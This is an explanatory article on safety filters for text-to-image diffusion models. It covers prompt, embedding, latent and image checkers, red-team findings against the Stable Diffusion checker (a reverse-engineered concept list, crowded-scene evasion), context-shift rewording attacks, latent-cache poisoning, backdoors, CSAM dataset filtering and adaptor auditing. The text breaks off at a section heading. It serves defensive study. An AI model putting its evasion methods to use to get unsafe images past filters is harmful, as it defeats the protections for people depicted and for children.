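# Where safety filters can and cannot detect attacks on text-to-image generation

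## How a diffusion model makes an image and where a filter can check it

In text-to-image generation, a user types a description, or prompt, and within seconds a machine-learning model returns a picture that matches it more or less well. The technique became widely used in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a generator whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion gained more than 10 million users within two months. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) puts the users of today's generators in the billions.

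The same models can produce pornography, gore, hateful imagery and convincing pictures of real people in scenes that never happened. Companies that run them therefore set content rules and enforce them with safety filters, programs that inspect a request or its result and block what breaks the rules. Some users try to get past the filters, for example with adversarial prompts, which are worded to obtain forbidden content while passing the checks. Whether a filter catches such an attempt depends a good deal on what the filter inspects, which depends on where it is placed in the process that turns words into pixels.

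Most research on that process concerns diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion is one such model, and Zhang and colleagues note that most published attacks and defences are tested on it.

### From the prompt to the picture

Software first cuts a harmless prompt, such as "a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A pretrained network called a text encoder then turns the tokens into lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. From then on, the image network works only with these numbers, not the words.

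Such a list of numbers is an embedding: it stands for a text or an image, and training places it so that similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

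Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the bicycle prompt has the embedding (3, 4, 0), "a crimson bike by some masonry" has (4, 3, 0), and "a bowl of soup" has (0, 3, 4). Each arrow has length 5, so the two bicycle prompts score (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while the first bicycle prompt and the soup prompt score 12 / 25 = 0.48. The two bicycle prompts have nearly the same embedding, even though they have almost nothing in common that a list of banned words could match.

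Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of an embedding, not its length, so doubling every number in the embedding leaves it unchanged. *SafeText* (2025), which describes a way of retraining the text encoder for safety, offers some evidence that ignoring length is reasonable. It found that the harmfulness of a generated image was more sensitive to the direction of an unsafe prompt's embedding than to its length.

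Meanwhile, the program prepares a starting point for the picture. Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which was slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that producing 50,000 pictures this way took about five days on one high-end graphics processor. They instead worked on a latent, a compressed form of the picture, and this method became the basis of Stable Diffusion. If the compression shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with a few numbers in each. For the bicycle there is no picture to compress yet, so the program fills the grid with random numbers, which are determined by a single number called the seed.

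The model can turn this static into a bicycle because of how it learned. In training, a program takes the latent z₀ of a real picture and mixes it with noise ε. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, give the rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here t counts the noising steps, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). At aₜ = 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 parts picture and 0.6 parts noise. The network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the embedding of the picture's caption, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of that estimate.

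Generation reverses this process, starting from a random latent. The network estimates the noise in the latent, a small routine removes part of that noise, and the cycle repeats. Each round is called a denoising step. An image commonly takes a few dozen steps; Friedrich and colleagues used 50.

Rearranging the mixing rule also yields a preview of the finished latent at any step:

estimated z₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · estimated noise) / √aₜ

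A filter can inspect this preview long before the picture is ready, but the preview is unreliable at the start. It multiplies any error in the noise estimate by √((1 − aₜ)/aₜ), a factor that is about 4.9 when aₜ is 0.04 and falls to 0.75 by the time aₜ reaches 0.64.

What ties all this to the prompt is cross-attention, the operation by which each region of the forming picture draws on the words. Rombach and colleagues built it into the network with a formula that was already standard in language models:

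Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The network computes a query (Q), which is a list of numbers, for each region of the current latent, the partly formed image. It also computes a key (K) and a value (V) for each token of the encoded prompt. QKᵀ scores every region against every token, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of each query and key, keeps the scores from growing with that length. Softmax converts each region's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The region then receives the weighted sum of the tokens' values.

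Suppose a region in the middle of the canvas scores 2 for "bicycle", 1 for "wall" and 0 for "red", ignoring other tokens. Softmax raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the region takes most of its content from "bicycle". With a different starting latent, the prompt supplies the same keys and values but the region has a different query, so it may score highest for "wall" and fill with bricks.

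So the picture depends on more than the words. It also depends on the starting latent and on the weights, which compute the queries, keys and values in the first place. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much this matters for safety. They trained a model on images from which they had removed everything that an automatic safety classifier flagged, then ran 256 prompts through it with 16 seeds each. The prompts came from a test set written mostly to provoke unsafe pictures. For 57 percent of the prompts no seed gave an unsafe image, and for 2 percent every seed did. For the remaining 40 percent or so the outcome varied with the seed. A filter that reads only the prompt must give one verdict on each of these, and whichever verdict it gives will be wrong for some of the pictures. (An automatic classifier also judged the results, so part of the variation may come from borderline pictures that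 it scored inconsistently.)

The model's weights also affected how often it produced unsafe images. On the full test set of 10,000 prompts, the model trained without flagged images produced unsafe images 16.6 percent of the time. An otherwise identical model, trained on a set in which 9.6 percent of the images were unsafe, did so 26.4 percent of the time. Both were flow-matching transformers, a newer type of model related to the original design that also turns noise into an image step by step.

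Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. Ho and Salimans introduced it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), and DALL·E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion adopted it, according to *Generative Models* (2026). At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it. The program multiplies the difference by a number called the guidance scale and adds the result to the prediction made without the prompt. If one entry is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a guidance scale of 7 turns it into 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9.

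When the last step is over, a decoder converts the latent into pixels in a single pass, and the bicycle is ready to show.

### Where a check can stand

This sequence offers four places for a safety check.

| What the check reads | When it runs | Image-making work already spent |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt text | Before the text encoder | None |
| The prompt's embedding | After the text encoder | Only the encoding |
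| Latents, or the network's internal activations | During the denoising steps | Some of the steps |
| The finished image | After the decoder | All of it |

*InGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba on filters for current open-weight models such as Qwen-Image and FLUX, groups the first and last rows as an "outer guardrail" and the middle two as an "inner" one. An outer check doesn't use the generator's internals, so an operator can add it to any model or keep it when replacing the model. On the text side, however, it needs a second language model to read the prompt from scratch. Operators are pushed towards small language models for speed, and *InGuard* argues that these are less accurate. An embedding check reuses the work of the generator's own text encoder, which is usually larger. It checks the same embeddings that guide image generation, but it works only with generators that share that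 encoder.

Both of these checks have to predict an image that does not exist yet. Yang and colleagues describe a gap between prompt safety and image safety, and the experiment with the 16 seeds gives an idea of its size. A check on the finished image avoids this gap, which is the main argument for using one. Stable Diffusion ships with a filter of this kind. Its drawback is that it runs last, so the operator has already run every denoising step by the time it blocks an image. Detectors that read the latents during generation are meant to get most of the same evidence earlier, from a blurred preview of the image.

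Services usually combine checks. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the common arrangement as a prompt checker, a diffusion model and an image checker. The user receives a picture only if both checkers approve. If each checker misses 20 percent of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4 percent. But combining them also increases false alarms. If each wrongly stops 5 percent of harmless requests, the pair stops 9.75 percent. The assumption of independence also favors the defender, because a person who designs an adversarial prompt is looking for one that both checkers miss.

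If users can upload pictures, the first check can examine those as well as the text prompt. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company's current service checks the prompt, any uploaded pictures, the two together, and finally the output.

### Where an attack can act

The network's work at each step amounts to one function:

estimated noise = F(zₜ, t, c; θ)

where zₜ is the current latent, t the step number, c the embedding of the prompt and θ the weights. Apart from the step number, which follows a fixed schedule, an attacker can try to influence every item in the brackets.

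The wording of the prompt determines c, so an attacker can change c by rewording the prompt. Researchers have studied this attack the longest. Zhang and colleagues sort its variants by whether they change single characters, words, or whole sentences. They add that the defences of the time handled prompts that explicitly named forbidden content fairly well, but did less well when prompts left out the words that would give it away.

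An attacker can influence the latent zₜ through an input picture or a stored latent. Many services edit images as well as create them, and an uploaded picture, once encoded, enters the computation in the latent or alongside it. The prompt can then be bland because the picture carries the unsafe content. To save computing time, a service can also keep partly denoised latents from earlier requests and start from one of them when a similar prompt comes in. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) showed that content planted in such a store, such as a logo, can appear in other people's pictures.

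The last thing an attacker can change is θ. Someone who supplies or retrains a model can build in a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the model produce the attacker's chosen content when a trigger appears. Research on backdoors is newer for image generators than for classifiers, and *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the understanding of backdoors in diffusion models as still in its infancy.

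When an attacker plants the latent, the victim's prompt may be harmless. A prompt filter that passes it has classified the text correctly, and better text classification won't help because the attack is in the latent, which the filter doesn't check.

### Generators that are not diffusion models

Some large commercial services no longer work this way, or do so only in part. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generator as an autoregressive model, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E series, which used diffusion. An autoregressive model builds a picture the way a language model builds a sentence, predicting one token at a time based on the tokens before it. Each token represents a piece of the image. Halfway through, only part of the picture exists, whereas a diffusion model would have a noisy version of the whole picture. GPT-4o may also use diffusion,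 though. The newsletter Interconnects relayed a guess that it makes a first version autoregressively and passes it to a diffusion model for finishing.

Checks on the prompt text and the finished image carry over to autoregressive generators because neither depends on what happens in between, but findings about diffusion internals may not. The evidence comes mostly from related work on concept erasure, which retrains a model so that it can no longer draw a given thing. *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) reports that erasure methods designed for diffusion do not transfer well to autoregressive generators. *VCE* (2025) offers the explanation that a diffusion model holds one latent for the whole image, so an intervention can reach all of it at once, whereas an autoregressive model handles local patches in sequence. *Obliviate* (2026) also treats this difference as fundamental. Because erasing a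 concept is different from detecting one, these results don't prove that detectors that read latents would fail on autoregressive models, but developers would have to build and test such detectors afresh.

### How to score a filter

Two rates describe how a filter performs on ordinary traffic. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Both are needed to judge a filter, because one that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate.

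Even a filter with a low false positive rate can be wrong in most of its refusals when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. The filter blocks 80 harmful prompts and 4,995 harmless ones, so more than 98 percent of its refusals are mistakes. On a test set that is half harmful, only about 6 percent would be.

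Two other rates measure how well a system withstands attack. The bypass rate is the share of adversarial prompts that pass every check, whether or not the picture is harmful. The attack success rate is the share that pass every check and also produce a harmful picture. If 120 of 200 adversarial prompts pass every check and 50 of those produce a harmful picture, the bypass rate is 60 percent and the attack success rate is 25 percent. The two rates can differ widely because rewording a prompt until it passes a filter often removes whatever made the picture harmful. Jin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the picture also matches the original, forbidden prompt.

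An attack's measured success rate can depend more on who or what judges the results than on anything else. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. The average attack success rate was 96.0 percent when the judge matched keywords and 2.7 percent when a language model scored the answers against a set of instructions. If the keywords were refusal phrases, as is common, the first figure is really a bypass rate.

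*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), also written for language models, warns that a single attack success rate can vary because the attack, the model and the judge all involve randomness. It recommends comparing the rate with a baseline, the share of unmodified prompts that produce a violation. In image generators, much of the randomness comes from the seed, and a user can keep trying new seeds. A prompt that passes the checks and gives a harmful picture for one seed in ten will probably look safe in a test that runs it once. Over 16 independent tries, the chance of at least one harmful picture is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent.

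## The Stable Diffusion safety checker and other judges of the finished image

Research on judging finished images usually starts with Stable Diffusion's own safety checker. Its developers added it to the code in August 2022, three days before they publicly released the model. They published the checker without documentation and stored the concepts it blocks only as embeddings, without the words. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed how the checker works from its code.

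### How the checker decides

Once the decoder has produced the pixels, the program passes the picture through CLIP's image encoder, which returns an embedding of 768 numbers. CLIP's training places pictures and captions in the same space, so the program can compare a picture directly with a phrase. It computes the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and each of 17 fixed text embeddings, which stand for sensitive concepts. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any score is above its threshold, the user gets a black rectangle instead of the picture. (These thresholds look low, but in CLIP even a good caption usually scores well below 0.5 against its own picture.)

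A second list contains three "special care" concepts, all describing children. A match with one of these makes the filter a little stricter by lowering the thresholds for the other 17 concepts by 0.01, but doesn't block the picture by itself.

As a toy example, suppose each embedding has three numbers, the checker blocks two concepts, and the picture's embedding is (1, 2, 2), which has a Euclidean length of 3.

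| Concept | Embedding | Score | Threshold | Lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked concept A | (0, 4, −3) | 2 / (3 × 5) = 0.133 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Blocked concept B | (6, 2, −3) | 4 / (3 × 7) = 0.1905 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Special care concept | (−3, −2, 6) | 5 / (3 × 7) = 0.238 | 0.22 | none |

The picture passes the ordinary thresholds for both A and B. But its special care score of 0.238 is above 0.22, so the program lowers the threshold for B to 0.19. The picture's score for B is just above that, so the program blanks the picture.

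### What the 2022 list covered

Rando and colleagues uncovered the hidden words by running long lists of English words through CLIP's text encoder and looking for embeddings that matched the stored ones. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. None covered violence or gore, and the team easily produced violent pictures that the checker let through. The checker also did not limit realistic pictures of real people. The developers explained that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content. Rando and colleagues thought this reason was fair but did not justify hiding the words, because people who built applications on Stable Diffusion could not tell that they needed a separate filter for violence.

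The checker also raised false alarms. When the team asked for harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they put Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman in the same scene. It also flagged some abstract images. The team did no systematic count of false alarms, but later work found a broader pattern in other filters. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined three widely used classifiers for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images. The classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities, and made more mistakes on younger people and people with lighter skin.

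The checker missed explicit content in crowded pictures because it computes one embedding for the whole image, and every extra object pulls that embedding away from any single concept. As a rough model, suppose each object contributes a vector of equal length, the vectors are at right angles to one another, and the embedding is their sum. An explicit figure that scores 0.25 on its own would score 0.25/√2, or about 0.177, if the picture also contained one unrelated object. That is below every threshold on the list. Rando and colleagues confirmed that unrelated detail reliably weakened the filter. They suggested cutting the picture into segments and checking each one, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

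### Classifiers that learn from examples

Later designs mostly kept CLIP's image encoder and changed what comes after it. Q16 is named after the question about offensive content in a standard questionnaire for documenting data sets. It replaces hand-picked words with prompt-tuning, which *DiffGuard* (2024), a paper about checking prompts, describes as a way to steer CLIP towards classifying inappropriate images. Training starts with two text embeddings, one for acceptable pictures and one for inappropriate ones, and adjusts them until each lies closest to the pictures that people rated that way, without changing CLIP itself. The finished embeddings need not correspond to any phrase, so they can cover a broader idea than "nude" or "explicit content". But Q16 only classifies an image as acceptable or inappropriate, so an operator can't use it to allow nudity while banning gore.

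A 2023 study called *Unsafe Diffusion* introduced a classifier that does separate the two. It adds a small neural network to CLIP's image encoder, with a separate output, or head, for each of five categories: nudity, violence, disturbing, hateful and political. Each head learns from labelled pictures which combinations of numbers in the embedding matter for its category. The drawback, as Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Espresso*, is that every new category needs its own labelled pictures. They trained a version for comparison on 776 pictures, of which 196 were unacceptable and only 35 were hateful.

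Researchers still use the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier to score generators. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares diffusion models with multimodal language models that can draw, and uses the classifier as a second judge after OpenAI's moderation service. Both judges rated the language models' pictures as unsafe more often than the diffusion models' pictures. Their agreement is some reassurance, though they could share blind spots. One possible blind spot is AI-generated images, because many classifiers were trained on photographs. *UnsafeBench* (2024) found that classifiers are less accurate on AI-generated images because these differ from real ones in quality, style and layout. It offers a moderation tool, PerspectiveVision, built to do better on generated images.

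### Espresso: comparing with two concepts

Das and colleagues went back to comparing the picture with phrases, but with two phrases instead of one. In their view, the trouble with the original checker is that it measures only closeness to something forbidden. An attacker can escape by moving the picture's embedding away from the forbidden concept in any direction at all. Their filter, Espresso, pairs each unacceptable concept with an acceptable one and asks which of the two the picture is closer to. If u is the cosine similarity to the unacceptable concept and a the similarity to the acceptable one, the filter computes

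P(unacceptable) = e^(100u) / (e^(100u) + e^(100a))

and chooses the likelier label. Only the difference between u and a matters. If u is 0.21 and a is 0.20, the result is e/(e + 1), or about 73 percent, and Espresso blocks the picture.

This helps in the rough model of crowded pictures. An unrelated object shrinks both similarities by the same factor, to about 0.148 and 0.141, and the result falls only to 67 percent, so the picture is still flagged. In practice the added objects may not be neutral, and a violent picture full of peaceful detail could move closer to "peaceful".

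The choice of acceptable concept therefore matters a lot. After trying several opposites, the team settled on "clean" for nudity, "peaceful" for violence, "pleasing" for disturbing content and "loving" for hateful content. They rejected "clothed" for nudity because the filter then blocked pictures that showed only a little skin. For copyrighted characters and celebrities, the acceptable concept is the broader class, such as "robot" for R2D2. The team then retrained CLIP to push the two sides of each pair further apart, using just ten unacceptable and ten acceptable prompts per concept, with one picture each.

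*Espresso* tested its filter against the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier on pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unacceptable pictures came from I2P, a public set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and the acceptable ones from 200 captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The paper also ran five published attack methods, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of both the generator and the filter. For each filter in the table, "worst attack" is the method that got the most pictures past it.

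| Category | Missed: *Unsafe Diffusion* | Missed: Espresso | False alarms: *Unsafe Diffusion* | False alarms: Espresso | Missed under worst attack: *Unsafe Diffusion* | Missed under worst attack: Espresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39% | 14% | 1% | 1% | 95% | 40% |
| Violence | 90% | 20% | 1% | 8% | 91% | 38% |
| Disturbing | 89% | 53% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 70% |
| Hateful | 100% | 42% | 1% | 6% | 100% | 37% |

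Espresso missed fewer pictures in every category but raised more false alarms for violent and hateful content. Its results for "disturbing" and "hateful" are still poor, which Das and colleagues attribute to the vagueness of those words. The way they chose the test pictures may also contribute. They selected them by prompt, and a prompt that tends to produce unsafe images will not do so with every seed, so some of the "misses" may be harmless pictures that a filter was right to pass. This would inflate the miss rates of both filters, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than the absolute numbers.

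The paper also derives a guarantee. Suppose an attacker could alter the picture's embedding x directly, by adding a change δ. If g is the probability that Espresso gives to "unacceptable" and Γ is the value above which it blocks, then the verdict cannot change as long as

|δ| ≤ (1 − k / (k + 2|g − Γ|)) · |x|

where k is the multiplier in the exponent, 100 in the formula above. With Γ at 0.5 and g at its maximum of 1, the bracket comes to 1 − 100/101. Even at its most confident, the filter has a guarantee only against changes of about 1 percent of the embedding's length. A real attacker controls only the prompt and has much less freedom than this, so the filter can hold up against larger changes than the theorem covers, but the evidence for that comes from the attack tests.

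### Harmless surroundings still cause misses

More capable classifiers have trouble with crowded scenes too. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied "context shifts", in which changing the harmless parts of a scene makes a classifier miss the unsafe part. For example, most classifiers easily block a picture of one nude person and nothing else, but may pass one of the same person among clothed people.

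The team used generative AI tools to make 36,000 NSFW pictures with widely varied settings, then ran image classifiers on them, including the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini. The classifiers misjudged between 4.1 and 36 percent of the nude and sexual content. The team then trained a language model on these failures to reword new prompts, which made evasion up to six times as likely. The effect carried over from open generators to commercial image and video systems, including DALL-E 3, Sora, Nano Banana and Veo 3. With DALL-E 3, the chance of getting an NSFW picture rose from 0 to over 50 percent.

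The team built the collection to explore difficult surroundings, so its miss rates are a poor guide to those on ordinary traffic. But the old checker's method cannot be the only cause of the misses, because GPT-4o and Gemini also failed on some of these pictures, and they do not compare a single embedding with a short list of phrases.

Such a collection could be used to train classifiers, since it consists of unsafe pictures in the settings where they tend to go wrong. Checking segments of each picture, as Rando and colleagues proposed, would also address the problem directly. But it requires running the classifier several times per picture, and false alarms add up as they do when a service combines checkers. If errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 1 percent per segment becomes nearly 10 percent for a picture cut into ten.

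### What a check on the picture can and cannot catch

Whatever their accuracy, image checkers examine the finished image, where unsafe content must appear to do harm. They therefore apply whether the prompt is blunt, disguised or innocent, and whether the unsafe content came from an uploaded picture, a stored latent or a backdoor in the weights. For this reason, commercial services such as OpenAI's check outputs as well as prompts, and benchmarks such as *JailbreakDiffBench* measure image checkers separately.

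A checker can flag only the categories that its developers gave it. The 2022 list had no entry for violence, so violence alone did not trigger the checker. If an attacker plants a logo through a shared store of latents, the logo is plainly visible in the finished picture, but a classifier for nudity and gore would not block it. Such a classifier would also pass a realistic picture of a politician at an event that never took place, because the harm depends on facts outside the picture. In *Is Safety Checker Still Safe?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Stable Diffusion's checker also missed covert offensive text, and they proposed an extension that catches it without any new training. Developers can close such gaps one at a time, but usually only after someone has found them.

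### When the user decides whether the checker runs

Accuracy matters only if the checker runs. A company that offers an image generator through a website runs the checker on its own computers, where users can't access it. With a model that anyone can download, the checker is a separate program that runs after the decoder, and whoever runs the model can skip it. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) say the main challenge in making open models safe is that input and output classifiers are easy to remove.

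Two common responses are to filter the training data so that the model never learns the unwanted content, and to have the platforms that host modified models screen them before distributing them. Researchers have tested both mainly on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Reports of AI-generated CSAM to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues, and to more than 1.5 million in 2025, according to a WebWire press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

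### Filtering the training data

Rando and colleagues expected careful selection of training data to work much better than any output filter. Removing known abuse images isn't enough, because image models can combine concepts they learned separately. Child-safety groups therefore recommend removing all pictures of children from data sets that also contain adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations.

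Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well this works. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways to find pictures of children. Some searched captions for keywords or had a language model read them. Others estimated age from faces or asked a vision-language model a question about the picture. They tested these methods on two sets of captioned web images labeled by people, about 10,000 from CC3M and about 2,000 from LAION-Face.

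The best method combined a question-answering model with a long keyword list and found 93.9 percent of the pictures of children in the CC3M sample. It also flagged 35 percent of the pictures without children, and about two of every three pictures it flagged were false alarms. The best method that used captions alone found 58.8 percent of the pictures of children in the same sample. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a summary from CISPA, the German research centre where Creţu works, gives 94 percent as the result for the evaluated methods in general, but the paper it summarizes reports that figure only for the best one.

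On LAION-Face, the most effective combination found 92.4 percent of the pictures of children, with 13.3 percent false alarms. But it relied on commercial services, and the team estimated that labelling all 34 million images would take 11,920 days and cost $23,400. They instead used the cheaper method from CC3M, which found 87.3 percent. They estimated that this left about 519,000 pictures of children in the filtered set.

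Next they trained image models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. They could not test for CSAM itself, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked human raters whether each picture showed one. They measured difficulty by the number of queries a person needs before success becomes likely, calculated from the chance of success per query as for repeated seeds earlier.

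By this measure, a modest reduction in each query's chance of success gives little protection. If filtering halves that chance from 50 to 25 percent, the number of queries needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one success rises from 5 to 11, which adds a minute or two for a determined user.

The actual results were in this range. A person needed at most 12 prompts to get the stand-in from a filtered model with high probability. Koltermann puts the added effort at up to about ten prompts. So filtering had an effect, and the children that the filtered models drew also looked older. But the team found that further training can bring a filtered concept back, even after perfect filtering. They conclude that current methods give "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models".

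Filtering also changed pictures unrelated to abuse. The filtered models were worse at drawing playgrounds, and when prompted for a mother, they drew older women without the babies that the unfiltered models often included.

A child wearing glasses is an imperfect substitute for the real target, and the team trained on far smaller data sets than commercial developers do. They think filtering is less effective on larger data sets, because a method that misses a fixed share of the pictures leaves more of them behind. The filtering experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, described earlier, suggests the same for unsafe content in general.

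### Auditing modified models without generating anything

If further training can restore what filtering removed, the products of that training are worth examining. Most people who adapt an open image model use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. The addition, called an adaptor, is only a few megabytes. People share adaptors on sites such as CivitAI and Hugging Face, most of them for harmless purposes such as a drawing style, but offenders also make and trade adaptors for CSAM.

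A hosting site would normally test a suspicious adaptor by generating pictures with it, but generating CSAM is illegal in the United States, whatever the reason. The adaptor's description isn't much help either, because uploaders can write whatever they like in it. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, looked at 63,288 adaptors on a large platform and found that only 21 percent came with a detailed record of their training.

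Suriyakumar and colleagues, a team from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, found a way to test an adaptor without producing a picture. In Gaussian probing, the auditor loads the adaptor into the base model and starts the denoising process from random noise, without designing a prompt. At each step a program records the activity in chosen layers of the network. It never decodes the latent, so no picture exists at any point. The adaptor's signature is the average of these recordings over T denoising steps and m random starts:

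signature = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H(t, j)

where H(t, j) is the recorded activity at step t of start j. A simple classifier, trained on the signatures of adaptors of known type, then decides whether a new one is harmful.

The team tested the method on about 1,000 harmless and adult adaptors from CivitAI and on CSAM adaptors that remained with authorised organisations. It identified all of the CSAM adaptors, of which 18 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. It wrongly flagged under 1 percent of the harmless adaptors for the two older models and 4.2 percent for FLUX.1-dev, where practical and security constraints limited the team to 4 random starts instead of 512. It also flagged a few percent of the adult adaptors, though the team notes that some of those may have had CSAM in their training data.

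The press release reports 100 percent accuracy, but the paper warns against reading the result as near-perfect detection in practice. That warning is sensible because the samples are so small. A method that misses 15 percent of such adaptors would still find all of a group of 18 about one time in twenty. False alarms would also be a burden, because people train hundreds of thousands of new adaptors in a month. At a rate of 4.2 percent, every 100,000 harmless uploads would produce 4,200 false alarms, and reviewers could not settle any of them by generating a picture.

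The probes seem to respond more to content than to how the adaptor was trained. The team compared them with a classifier that reads the raw weights, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On adult and harmless adaptors from CivitAI, both methods scored about 0.92. But the adult adaptors tended to make larger changes to the weights, and the raw-weight classifier had partly learned to measure the size of those changes. When the team removed these size differences, the raw-weight classifier's AUROC fell to 0.83, while Gaussian probing's rose slightly to 0.94.

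Africa and colleagues do not run the model. They also read the weights, but keep only the direction of the main change, not its size. In the simplest case, an adaptor's change to one table of weights has the form γ · w · aᵀ. Given an input x, it adds γ(a · x)w to the output. The list a determines when the adaptor acts, w determines what it adds, and γ is its strength. If w is (0.6, 0.8), a is (1, 0) and γ is 2, the change is a table with the rows (1.2, 0) and (1.6, 0). Doubling γ doubles every entry, but the output still moves in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Singular value decomposition, a standard operation, recovers this direction from the table. Africa and colleagues do this for 16 cross-attention tables in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and join the results into a list of 12,480 numbers for a simple classifier.

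As a lawful substitute for training harmful adaptors, the team used synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, and tested whether an adaptor's weights revealed which age group it had learned. Their method's AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a broader test with 957 adaptors in seven categories, Gaussian probing did slightly better, at 0.986 to 0.976, and combining the two methods gave at least 0.993. The age classifier made no confident misclassifications on 627 adaptors unrelated to age, which matters because most of the uploads it would check in practice would be harmless.

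Their study does not establish whether a classifier trained on age alone would recognise an adaptor for CSAM, which combines children with sexual content. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested real CSAM adaptors, but their method detects whether someone trained an adaptor on forbidden material, and does not cover harmful abilities that arise when a user combines several adaptors or merges models. Hosting sites cannot screen adaptors that people share privately, though Africa and colleagues suggest that their method could also flag files found elsewhere, since it needs only the weights.

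## JailbreakDiffBench compares keyword lists, classifiers and language models

Researchers who propose a safety filter usually test it on prompts they chose themselves, so results from different papers are hard to compare. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin et al., ICCV 2025) tests twelve prompt checkers on the same prompts and seven image checkers on the same images. It then runs five published types of attack against a complete system that checks both the prompt and the generated image.

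### The prompts and their labels

The 10,000 harmless prompts come from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that real users typed into Stable Diffusion. The 3,750 harmful ones come from sources including DiffusionDB, the forum 4chan, the model-sharing site CivitAI, Reddit, Discord and earlier research collections. MMA-Diffusion, a published attack method, supplied another 2,000 adversarial prompts. Five people labelled the material independently, and a label needed at least three votes. If no label had three, the five discussed the case until they agreed.

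Researchers, including the Espresso team, often use the 4,703 prompts in I2P, an earlier collection, as harmful test material. JailbreakDiffBench's annotators judged 36.3 percent of them to be safe or unrelated to image safety. They labeled another 35.1 percent as copyright infringement, a category that the original labels lacked, and only 122 prompts as sexual content. A study that treats all of I2P as harmful will therefore count many of a filter's correct approvals as misses, though some prompts with harmless wording may still produce inappropriate images.

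JailbreakDiffBench labels prompts using nine categories of harm, some of which are broadly defined. Copyright infringement covers any request for a famous character or a brand logo, and disinformation covers any prompt that mentions a political figure or a celebrity. A request for a flattering portrait of a president therefore counts as harmful, although many services would allow it.

### How the four kinds of prompt filter work

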